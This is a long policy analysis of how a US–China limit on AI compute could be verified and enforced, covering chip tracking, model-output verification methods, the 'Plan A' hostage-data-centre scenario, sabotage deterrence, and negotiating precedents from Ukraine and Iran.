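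American officials will rely mostly on companies' records to monitor chips and data centres. Under the Commerce Department's export rule, suppliers must ask what checks a data centre makes on its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which officials could compare with the companies' reports.

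Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it is too early to know how well the rule works. Even if it succeeds, it will do so mainly by threatening foreign companies with the loss of American chips. Washington would have much less leverage over a Chinese state data centre that runs on Chinese chips.

### Tests of the verification tools

#### Locating a chip

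Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that customers could install themselves to monitor their chips, including the chips' locations. The software could help an honest company find missing equipment, and wide use would show how often it reports the wrong location under normal conditions. Wide use would show much less about how well the software works against an owner who wants to fake a chip's location, because such an owner is unlikely to install it.

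#### Checking which model produced an answer

Researchers have published more precise results on whether an answer came from the model a company says it used. The question matters commercially because a company could charge for a large model and run a cheaper one.

The AI company Prime Intellect published one such method, TOPLOC, in January 2025. While the model writes its answer, the operator stores a small fingerprint of the calculations. A checker with a copy of the declared model then processes the same text and compares the fingerprints. Prime Intellect reported that, in its tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the user's question or the precision of the numbers, with no false alarms, even when the operator and checker used different types of chip. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces.

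Adam Karvonen and colleagues published an alternative, Token-DiFR, in November 2025. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the operator and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance. The checker can then work out which token the declared model should have chosen at each step. The two choices will sometimes differ even if the operator ran the declared model, but a different model produces many more differences. In tests against a compressed version of the declared model, 300 tokens were enough for the method to rate a compressed sample as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time.

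These results are encouraging for a treaty that requires companies to run only approved models. However, the checker needs a copy of the model, which its owner may regard as a secret. The tests also mostly simulated a company cutting costs, not a government with a large budget for deception. Finally, the methods cover only the answers that the operator hands over, so every answer may pass even if half the chips in the building are doing something else.

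Even a very low rate of false alarms could cause trouble in a large inspection system. If a checker examined 10,000 samples a day and falsely accused an honest operator once in every 1,000 samples, it would raise 10 false alarms a day. The two governments would need to agree on how many alarms justify a visit, or inspectors would soon learn to ignore them.

#### Limiting what the checks reveal

A useful check must also keep secrets from leaking. The minimal-disclosure research that Daley describes offers a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks. But a rival state could use several tasks together, repeat its questions over many months, and combine the answers with satellite images or other intelligence. Daley therefore doubts that the existing results settle what would happen against a state, and he wants researchers to test for leakage under these conditions.

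#### The missing test

No working agreement on compute exists, so nobody has tested these tools against a state that signed one, admitted inspectors and then tried to cheat. Most of the satellite evidence is of buildings that companies were not trying to hide. Smuggling cases do involve hidden chips, but no inspectors were looking for them. In the laboratory tests, researchers chose which forms of cheating their own methods had to detect.

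The joint tests that Daley proposes could begin unofficially and would need to be short, because AI changes quickly. The United States and China could start with something even simpler than the tools above: inspectors from each country could count the chips in one of the other's working data centres, seal what they could, and return after a few months to see whether the numbers still matched. Chips break and operators replace them all the time, so even honest records would probably contain mistakes. A trial would show how many mistakes to expect, which inspectors need to know before they can treat a missing chip as a sign of cheating.

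## Scenarios and expert estimates: data centres the rival can shut down or destroy

Inspectors can report a violation, but they cannot stop a government that throws them out and starts a forbidden training run. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the American non-profit AI Futures Project, addresses this by having the United States and China each build their new data centres next door to the other. If their agreement broke down, each would have to destroy its own chips or lose them to its rival.

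AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the post that announced the scenario, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The figures are the project's own judgements, some drawn from models it built for the purpose, and no government has tried any part of the arrangement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

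In the story, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies keep developing AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together. Development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread what might otherwise happen in one year over perhaps a decade.

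### Why a broken deal could be worse than no deal

Unlike most proposals to limit compute, Plan A would let the number of chips grow enormously and restrain algorithms instead. It would do this partly through regulation and partly by making companies publish their training code, so that nobody profits much from a secret improvement. Plan A argues that a better algorithm would soon leak to anyone running a covert project, whereas inspectors can watch chips. Extra chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need more computing power.

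Tom Davidson explains the danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a criticism that the scenario's authors call constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would start racing again with far more chips than they had when they stopped. By Davidson's account, total compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The scenario's authors estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor $G$, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

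$$5^{\log_{10} G}$$

| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The last figure is unreliable because it extrapolates an uncertain estimate across four tenfold increases, and some experiments take time however many chips there are. But even if each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, an explosion in 2040 would still take about three weeks. That breakout time would be too short for any response that governments hadn't prepared in advance.

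### Making compute a hostage

According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, *Plan A* answers Davidson with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which an attack by either side would ruin both. Under the proposal, each country would risk losing the chips it adds after the deal begins.

A state could make its data centres hostages by giving its rival a kill switch. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, lists kill switches among the ways to make progress reversible. A switch could act within seconds and would require no troops. However, the owner would have physical access to the chips and years to disable the switch secretly, and the rival might be tempted to use it during a trade dispute.

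The other way is to choose vulnerable sites, and the story centres on this option. In it, American companies put their new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese companies put theirs in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites against the other. Each could still destroy its own machines as it withdrew, and would have good reason to, since its rival would otherwise get them.

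One author argues that sites further from the rival would be more dangerous. The two countries might fight over them, the owner might keep them, or both sides might decide that destroying them costs too much. Sites close to the rival's border are more likely to be destroyed, and destroying them doesn't require bombing.

Under the proposal, each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in storage, to use if the deal failed. These reserves would be much smaller than the original stocks but in proportion to the balance before the deal. Neither country would then gain anything by attacking the other's data centres. One author suggests also storing safer AI models, together with special chips that can run only those models, so that a renewed race would start from better technology.

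### Where the arrangement could fail

The demolition would have to destroy almost all of the compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a reserve of 15 units of compute and China has 5, and that the world's total has grown 100-fold, from 20 units to 2,000. The American sites in Mongolia hold about 990 units. If Chinese troops captured 10 of those units intact, about 1%, China would match the United States. After another 100-fold increase, 0.01% would be enough. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one critic suggested that a country could reach the same result by using a secretly built AI to plan how to move a few percent of the clusters out of reach.

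Another gap is that chip factories could replace the destroyed chips. If compute grew 100-fold in three years at a steady rate, the factories would produce nearly 80 times the original stock in the third year, enough to replace that stock in under five days. Destroying the data centres would therefore gain very little time unless the factories stopped too.

Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree. Canada would be hosting Chinese installations prepared for demolition next to its main ally, and Mongolia would risk a Chinese invasion whenever the deal seemed likely to fail. Under the scenario, other countries would get access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. That might persuade Mongolia and Canada, but they would be accepting a danger that the two great powers had moved out of their own territory.

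Electricity is a more practical difficulty. One reader, relying on a chatbot, put the capacity of Mongolia's grid at only about 2 gigawatts. An author replied that the builders would add power stations along with the data centres. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so a 100-fold increase means about 20 billion. Even if future chips did ten times as much work per watt as an H100, half of that computing power would draw about 1,450 gigawatts, roughly the total capacity of all power stations in the United States. The authors expect an economy run largely by robots to build all this, so the siting plan depends on their forecast of extremely fast growth.

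#### False alarms and ignored alarms

Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in flight. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that dangerous AI research gives no such signal. A government would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and it might destroy the data centres by mistake. It might also destroy them for reasons unrelated to AI. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain a relative advantage by destroying both countries' chips. American leaders might refuse the deal for that reason, and Chinese leaders might worry about what an unstable American president would do.

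The opposite mistake, overlooking a real violation, is at least as likely. By 2035 in the scenario, the US government pays each citizen a dividend worth $1.6 million a year, linked to the production of compute. A president who ordered the demolition would probably end those payments. As the data centres become more valuable, both governments have more reason to keep the deal, but also more reason to overlook a violation. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that in Plan A's own examples of failure, the monitoring often works and the people in charge explain the warnings away.

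Governments would also need a way to settle smaller disputes before either side resorted to destroying data centres. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The same critique asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without first agreeing on how to decide such cases.

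Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He also argued that even a loose arrangement, with public research and hostage data centres, would be better than the present race. That may be right if the deal holds, but Davidson's figures suggest that a failed deal could leave the world worse off than the race would have. A weak procedure for settling disputes could therefore do harm.

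### How much compute could stay hidden

Holding data centres hostage has no effect on chips that a country never declares. The authors expect these to be few, because they think investigators could use sales records to trace most chips outside the large data centres. A supplement to the scenario estimates how much of the world's AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if China began a year before the deal and the United States enforced it competently. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%.

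The point estimates vary from one text to another.

| Source of the estimate | Hidden compute | Equivalent, if the world has 200 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| The branch of the story about a covert Chinese project | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | 0.25% |
| One author's summary of the supplement | About 0.5% of world compute | 1 million H100-equivalents |
| The supplement's middle estimate | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 0.75% |
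| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5% of existing chips | 3 million H100-equivalents |

Some of the differences can be reconciled. The supplement's 1.5 million leaves out the chance that someone detects the project, and it would be 0.5% of the world stock if that stock had grown to 300 million by the time the deal began. Alexander's 1.5% is close to the top of the 80% range, so he may have chosen a cautious figure. But he also applies it to China's own chips, writing that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of them under inspection. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, 0.5% of the world total would be 5% of China's chips, more than three times his 1.5%.

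All these figures are more optimistic than the estimate from public data in *How to Catch a GPU*, which leaves roughly 5% of the world's chips unaccounted for. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary use, but Plan A still assumes a large improvement that nobody has demonstrated.

#### A small share is still a lot of compute

At the 40% efficiency used earlier, 500,000 H100s could perform about $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a year, six times the highest training threshold among the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares. Under those proposals, this would be a disastrous violation. Plan A can tolerate it because the declared data centres would have about 200 times as many chips working on AI research. By one reader's count, the covert project in the story doesn't reach superintelligence until about 2044.

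A breakthrough that made modest hardware far more useful could upset this calculation, and a covert project would learn of it quickly because research would be public. One author estimates that about 38% of overall progress would leak to covert projects under full publication, compared with about 7% if laboratories guarded their algorithms closely. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, an author argued in reply that such breakthroughs at low levels of compute have been rare, and that researchers have long looked for brain-like designs without success. This record is reasonable evidence about what human researchers can find, but weaker evidence about a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems could join the search.

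The growth of declared compute also makes diversion harder to rule out. One reader quotes the plan's aim as 99.99% confidence that monitors have verified 99.9% of compute. If the total grows from 200 million to 20 billion H100-equivalents, the unverified 0.1% grows from 200,000 to 20 million, which is 40 times the size of the covert project in the story. Monitors would have to become about 100 times more thorough to keep the possible diversion the same size.

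### The odds of breakdown, cheating and adoption

One author estimates that an international slowdown would have about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously decaying within ten years. The main precedents are arms treaties. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, while the United States left the Iran nuclear deal within three years. These examples make 50% plausible but are too few and too varied to support a precise number.

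If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6.7% a year. The deal would then have a 19% chance of failing within three years, by which time compute would have grown 100-fold, and only a 12.5% chance of lasting thirty years. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage that gives this kind of decay as the main reason for not simply stopping AI development. The passage favours resuming under good conditions over waiting for a treaty to collapse.

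Another author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20% in the first ten years. He calls this an overall judgement, not a model's output. The estimate is hard to reconcile with his remark that neither country may even attempt a large covert project, and with Alexander's report that one would need more than a decade to succeed. Presumably he is allowing for the possibility that the models are wrong. If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 40%. The same author gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well for a decade, so he must largely be assuming that the deal survives.

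The plan's authors don't expect governments to adopt it soon. One of them concedes that it probably won't happen, because the United States would have to decide to change course. According to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with Kokotajlo, he has already revised his estimate of the chance of adoption. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that a president could not simply order its adoption. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear property claims, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent.

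China might not want the deal either. The authors expect it to accept because it would otherwise lose the race, but a government that expected to catch up would have less reason to accept such an intrusive agreement. Kokotajlo agrees and adds that a Chinese recovery would make the United States keener on the deal. The two governments may also disagree about which of them is falling behind.

### Other ways to hold a rival back

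#### One jointly watched site

Instead of each keeping data centres that the other can shut down or destroy, the United States and China could train their most advanced models together in a single laboratory, somewhat as European countries share the particle accelerators at CERN. Inspectors would have only one site to watch, and staff from both countries could see everything, so there would be no need to publish the algorithms. But whoever controlled the site in a crisis would hold the most valuable computers in the world. Staff could also take ideas home to covert projects, and the two governments would have to agree on every important decision.

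#### The threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that requires no treaty, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations* lists the methods they discussed, from blackmailing insiders and quietly corrupting a training run to bombing data centres. The three believe the leading states are already roughly in this position. They also recommend building data centres in remote places, presumably so that an attack would kill fewer people.

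Hendrycks regards mutually assured compute destruction as a version of his own idea, and complained in the launch discussion that Plan A did not cite him. The AI Futures Project called this an oversight and promised a footnote. An important difference is that under Plan A, the governments agree in advance on what each will destroy and keep. Without such an agreement, a state whose data centre suddenly explodes has to guess whether its rival is enforcing a limit or starting a war.

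*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* observes that sabotage deters only if the threat is credible. Supporters therefore want governments to build their capacity for sabotage and make clear what would provoke it. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* argues that deterrence by sabotage is unrealistic and that the AI race already gives states more reason to strike a competitor's computers first. The threat of sabotage, like the bombing of Iran's inspected nuclear sites, would also give states a reason to build where outsiders can see less, making any limit harder to check.

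#### A full halt

The scenario also sketches an indefinite halt, called Plan S, and is sympathetic to it. A halt would avoid Davidson's problem if it also stopped the growth of compute. But if chip research and production continued, a later collapse of the halt could start a faster race than the one governments had stopped.

One critic in the launch discussion would go further and dismantle the industry itself, including the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines and the plants that make them. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train leading AI systems again. An author replied that the idea was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, although the researchers behind the MIRI draft treaty, who considered something similar, were not convinced that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

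The author's main worry was that hidden chips would matter more if few others existed. A covert project with 100,000 chips would be trivial beside Plan A's huge declared stock, but it might be the world's most powerful AI project after a general dismantling. The critic answered that most of the chips would wear out in about five years with no replacements, and that spies would probably find the project. His lifetime for a chip is a guess, and a careful government could run its chips gently and keep spares. But if he is roughly right about how long rebuilding would take, governments would have a decade or more to negotiate another halt if the first collapsed, compared with perhaps only days if Plan A collapsed and the demolition failed.

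## The negotiating record: objections on grounds of security and of principle

A government may reject a limit because it fears for its security or because it thinks the limit is wrong. Better inspections can ease the fear, but they do little to persuade a government that objects to foreign inspectors on principle. Negotiators of a compute limit would therefore want to know which objection they face.

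### A test, and why it is hard to apply

One way to tell the two kinds of objection apart is to ask whether a government would accept the limit under ideal conditions, where the checks catch every violation and reveal nothing else, the terms bind both sides equally, and someone compensates the government for any loss. Its objection rests on security if it would sign and on principle if it would still refuse. Complaints about unequal treatment fall in between, because they appeal to a principle but equal terms would settle them. Germany's complaint about the Rhineland was of this kind, at least as Hitler presented it.

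No negotiator can offer these ideal conditions, so the answer is always partly a guess. Governments also have reasons to hide it. A government that fears an attack may prefer to talk about sovereignty, because admitting the fear would reveal weakness. In 1963 Khrushchev complained of espionage without mentioning how weak his forces were. A government may also call its objection a matter of principle to raise its price, since a negotiator who admits that $10 billion would be enough is unlikely to get $20 billion.

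Public statements are therefore poor evidence. Jared Kushner, one of two American envoys trying to end the war in Ukraine, told reporters on 2 December 2026 that both sides' public positions differ greatly from what they say in private (Aktuálně.cz, *Trumpův muž popsal detaily jednání s Putinem. Třem klíčovým věcem se vyhnul*, 2026). Governments' answers to past offers are better evidence, because if a government changes its answer after one term changes, that term probably mattered to it.

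### Ukraine: who would leave Donetsk

Russia demands the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine still holds. The Irish Times' *Inside negotiators’ search for compromise on Ukraine territory* (2026) describes it as a strip about 50 miles long and 40 miles wide, with dozens of towns and villages. About 190,000 civilians live there, according to Mediafax's *„În negocierile pe Ucraina, în culise, se caută un compromis*. This makes the area much more like the Rhineland than the empty Sinai.

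In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed a 28-point peace plan under which Ukrainian troops would leave the strip, which would become a demilitarised zone. Russia would control the zone but could not station troops there. The plan capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000 but did not cap Russia's. A later American draft still did not require Russia to leave the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk it had captured, according to Censor.NET's *US proposes demilitarised zone without requiring Russia to leave Donetsk and Luhansk*, citing the Financial Times.

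#### Ukraine's answers

Ukrainian leaders objected mainly on security grounds. President Zelensky feared that the zone would give Russia time to regroup for another offensive. Oleksandr Merezhko, head of the Ukrainian parliament's foreign affairs committee, said Ukraine could not abandon its fortified positions in the region. He complained in Report.az's *Ukrainian officials reject latest Donbas proposal from US* (2026) that "they are trying to disguise the withdrawal." He also thought the Korean zone was a poor precedent because Ukraine's front line is far longer.

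Ukraine's proposals support this reading. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, said that Ukraine could accept a demilitarized zone if both armies withdrew and an international mission monitored it, preferably with Americans taking part (Avaz's *Ukrajina spremna da Donbas postane demilitarizirana zona*). Under Zelensky's 20-point draft of December 2025, both armies would pull back by agreed distances, and international forces would make sure that neither returned (Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở*, 2026). Ukrainians would have to approve the zone in a referendum, after a ceasefire of at least 60 days. By February 2026 Ukrainian negotiators were even discussing a Russian withdrawal that did not match their own.

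In November 2025 a Ukrainian diplomat told the UN Security Council that Ukraine would accept neither recognition of Russia's conquests nor any limit on the size of its armed forces. Ukraine dropped the second refusal in December, when Zelensky's draft set the army's peacetime strength at 800,000, close to its wartime size. Ukraine had also offered a cap of 250,000 during talks in 2022, when Russia wanted 85,000. Ukraine's objection to a cap was therefore mostly about the number, although its diplomat had presented it as a principle.

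Ukraine has continued to refuse to recognise Russia's conquests. In November 2026 American envoys backed a plan to redraw the administrative boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could claim both regions in full while Ukraine kept the towns it still held. Ukraine rejected it, and a Ukrainian source said the country would never recognise Russian control in fact or in law, according to Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc*, which draws on The Telegraph. Ukraine would have kept its fortified towns, so fear of losing them can't explain the refusal. Principle probably does, although Zelensky also argues that letting an aggressor take something would encourage another attack.

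#### Russia's answers and the state of the talks

Vladimir Putin was non-committal about a demilitarised zone. His adviser Yuri Ushakov said that Russia could accept one if Russian police or national guard troops patrolled it. A state that only feared the Ukrainian army should be satisfied if that army left under reliable monitoring. Ushakov's condition suggests that Russia also wants to control the land, a demand that inspection cannot satisfy. It is hard to see how policing towns in Donetsk would reduce the threat that Russia says NATO's expansion poses to its security.

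As a compromise, American officials suggested a joint Russian and Ukrainian civilian administration for the zone, but Ukrainian officials called the idea unrealistic. Negotiators also discussed making the zone a free-trade area as a form of compensation, but most of the local industry is in ruins and only one coal mine still operates.

Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, claims that all three governments had agreed on a demilitarised zone before an alleged drone attack on Putin's residence in December 2025. Lukashenko is a close ally of Russia. Ukraine denies the attack, and nobody has published such an agreement.

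The talks stalled in February 2026 and resumed in September (Ynet, *Putin meets Witkoff and Kushner in Moscow*, 2026). On 10 and 11 November, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Abu Dhabi for the first time in nine months. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no breakthrough on territory (Axadle, *Russia and Ukraine Report Progress in Peace Talks*, 2026). The Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia saw "good momentum" towards a deal by the New Year (Meduza, *Witkoff and Kushner arrive in Moscow for talks with Putin*, 2026), but Kushner said the territorial issue had reached "a certain impasse" (Fakti.bg, *Kushner claims Ukraine derailed progress toward peace over attack on Putin*).

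The Americans have since concentrated on Ukraine's security after the war. In early December they were still working out proposals with Ukraine and its European allies and had not yet given them to Russia, according to Infokava's *Witkoff and Kushner tell senators US never stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine* (2026). The envoys then met the British, German and French national security advisers in Washington (Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers of Britain* (2026)). Russian officials meanwhile insisted that Britain and France could not take part in the negotiations (UNN's *While the Kremlin rejects talks with London and Paris* (2026)).

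### Iran: a right to enrich and a fear of attack

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, as long as they comply with that ban. The article does not mention enrichment. Iran argues that the right includes enrichment, and the United States disagrees. Other countries' practice partly supports Iran, since Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons. But a state can give up enrichment, as the United Arab Emirates did in a 2009 agreement with the United States.

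In June 2026 Iran's official news agency reported that Tehran would insist on the right to enrich uranium and on keeping its enriched stockpile, according to The Times of Israel's *Tehran will insist on right to enrich uranium in nuclear talks* (2026). The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports that the talks have stalled over this disagreement.

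Iran accepted tight caps on enrichment in 2015 and kept to them for several years, so its claimed right to enrich seems to rule out a ban but not a low ceiling. In November 2026 the media reported a Qatari and Pakistani proposal to restore the old ceiling of 3.67%. The Iranian foreign ministry denied discussing any nuclear details, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). The United States was reportedly willing to unfreeze $6 billion to $9 billion of Iranian assets in return for a deal (Vesti's *Вашингтон и Тегеран сейчас не обсуждают ограничение обогащения урана* (2026)).

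Article IV is a weaker explanation for why Iran wants to keep uranium enriched to 60%, far more than most power stations need. Iran may be keeping it as a bargaining chip or as a short route to a bomb. Iran could defend the stockpile more easily in public as a treaty right than as a deterrent.

Iran also has a security objection, because the United States and Israel have bombed it in two successive years. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days after a ceasefire agreement in June 2026. Republic World quotes him asking why Iran should sign a deal that might be broken within two months and followed by another war.

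Perfect monitoring of Iran would not address his concern, which is whether the United States and Israel will attack after Iran has given up its uranium. This is Fearon's commitment problem. Monitoring American forces would help only a little, because bombers can reach Iran within a day. An objection based entirely on security can therefore remain even with perfect verification, if the objector fears something the inspectors aren't there to check.

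### Security objections to a limit on compute

#### Losing the lead

After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead in AI and "must stay ahead". He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. President Trump was blunter, saying at a press conference that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

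Equal terms would strengthen this objection, because the leader wants an unequal outcome. Friedman bases much of his case against Plan A, the scenario with hostage data centres, on this problem. Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman concludes that verification cannot help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. In his view, Plan A confuses political feasibility with technical legibility, meaning that outsiders can see whether a country is complying.

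A simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose the winner of the AI race gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, but there is a chance $r$ that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each country will accept a deal only if its share is at least what it expects from racing. If the United States thinks its chance of winning a race without a disaster is $p_U$, and China thinks its own chance is $p_C$, a deal to share the prize can satisfy both only if

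$$(p_U + p_C)(1 - r) \le 1$$

Suppose the United States puts its chance at 80% and China puts its own at 45%. The two add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the states is overconfident. If both think the risk of disaster is 10%, the United States will demand at least 72 and China at least 40.5, which together is more than there is to share. A deal becomes possible once both put the risk at 20% or more.

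The result depends on how confident each side is of winning and how dangerous it thinks the race is. The quality of monitoring doesn't appear in the formula, because the example assumes that both sides would keep the deal.

Plan A predicts that Chinese leaders will become more interested in a deal as they learn how important advanced AI is. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one that foreigners can inspect. In the terms of the example, China would value independence in a way that no share of the prize could capture.

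#### Cheating, spying and countries outside the deal

Engineers can do more about the fears of cheating and espionage than about the other objections. Their methods are still unfinished, and Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, much of the necessary work is behind schedule or not started. The scenario nevertheless moves from early prototypes to declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years.

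Friedman also disputes the claim that the monitoring would be "trustless", meaning that neither side would have to trust the other. Each would still have to trust the initial declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, and the people who decide what counts as a violation. Perfect checks would remove the need to trust the declarations and the equipment, but somebody would still have to interpret the rules.

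Countries outside the deal could weaken it in two ways. First, a third country might overtake both signatories while they held back. China's build-up made the United States less willing to limit itself under New START, but this risk looks less urgent for AI because Trump suggested in November that no other country was close to the United States and China. Second, chips or data centres could move to countries that had accepted no limit. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control essential parts of the chip supply chain, and Friedman expects them to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology in return for joining. Their demands would probably concern money and protection, so compensation could meet many of them, but nobody has estimated the price.

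### Sovereignty and the right to develop

China's official position on AI strongly resembles Iran's reading of Article IV. The Chinese government declared in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or political system. It also opposed using technological monopolies to block other countries' progress. Friedman describes Chinese policy as combining support for international AI safety with firm commitments to sovereignty, development rights and home-grown technology.

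American export controls give China a concrete reason to make this argument. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule of 16 November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China may dislike these controls largely because they apply to China and not to the United States. If so, it might accept a limit that bound both countries. Or it may object to any foreign ceiling on its technology. China's reaction to the controls cannot show which is true, because the United States has never combined them with an equal limit on itself.

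The two governments would also have to agree on what "equal" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 25.

| Rule for both countries | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present stocks | 100 | 25 | 4 to 1 |
| Cut stocks by half | 50 | 12.5 | 4 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | May disappear |

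A common ceiling and a freeze each treat the two countries alike in one sense. China could accept a common ceiling without giving up its claim to an equal right to develop, but the United States would lose its lead. A freeze would preserve that lead but require China to give up its claim and accept a formal ratio like the one Japan resented under the Washington Naval Treaty. Test conditions that specify "equal terms" therefore obscure much of what the two governments would argue about.

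China might also object to the inspectors. Friedman thinks the Chinese state is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. He doubts that the Communist Party would accept outside limits on its discretion. Its objection would be one of principle if it held that outsiders have no right to judge it, and closer to one of security if it feared, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq, that audits might weaken its hold on power. An outsider would have great difficulty telling which reason lay behind a refusal.

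### Is chip tracking a surveillance state?

Some critics of Plan A object on grounds of individual liberty. According to Astral Codex Ten, several said its rules on chips amounted to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Their worry is reasonable, since a government that can see and stop all large-scale computing has a powerful tool and may use it for more than its original purpose.

Scott Alexander replies that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and data centres would have to register with the government and admit inspectors. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run.

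His main comparison is with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register, undergo inspections and guard their stock, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Alexander admits that the rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages. But they have not restricted most people's freedom, and a month's supply of the drug still costs only about $14. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

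Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, ordinary progress would cancel a 5% increase in about seven weeks. He also roughly estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to about the 95th. A chip expert he consulted guessed a move from the 20th percentile to the 95th.

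He concedes two further costs to freedom:

- Companies could not train new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, after 2030. Alexander calls this a genuine cost, although he thinks such models might have become too expensive to give away by then.
- If production of ordinary phones and computers approached twice its present level, governments might have to tax them until manufacturers redesigned their chips so that they could not train AI.

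Plan A tries to make up for its ban on open-weight models by making companies publish the research behind their systems. It predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute. Alexander is less confident. He points out that a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban, without the parts that spread it.

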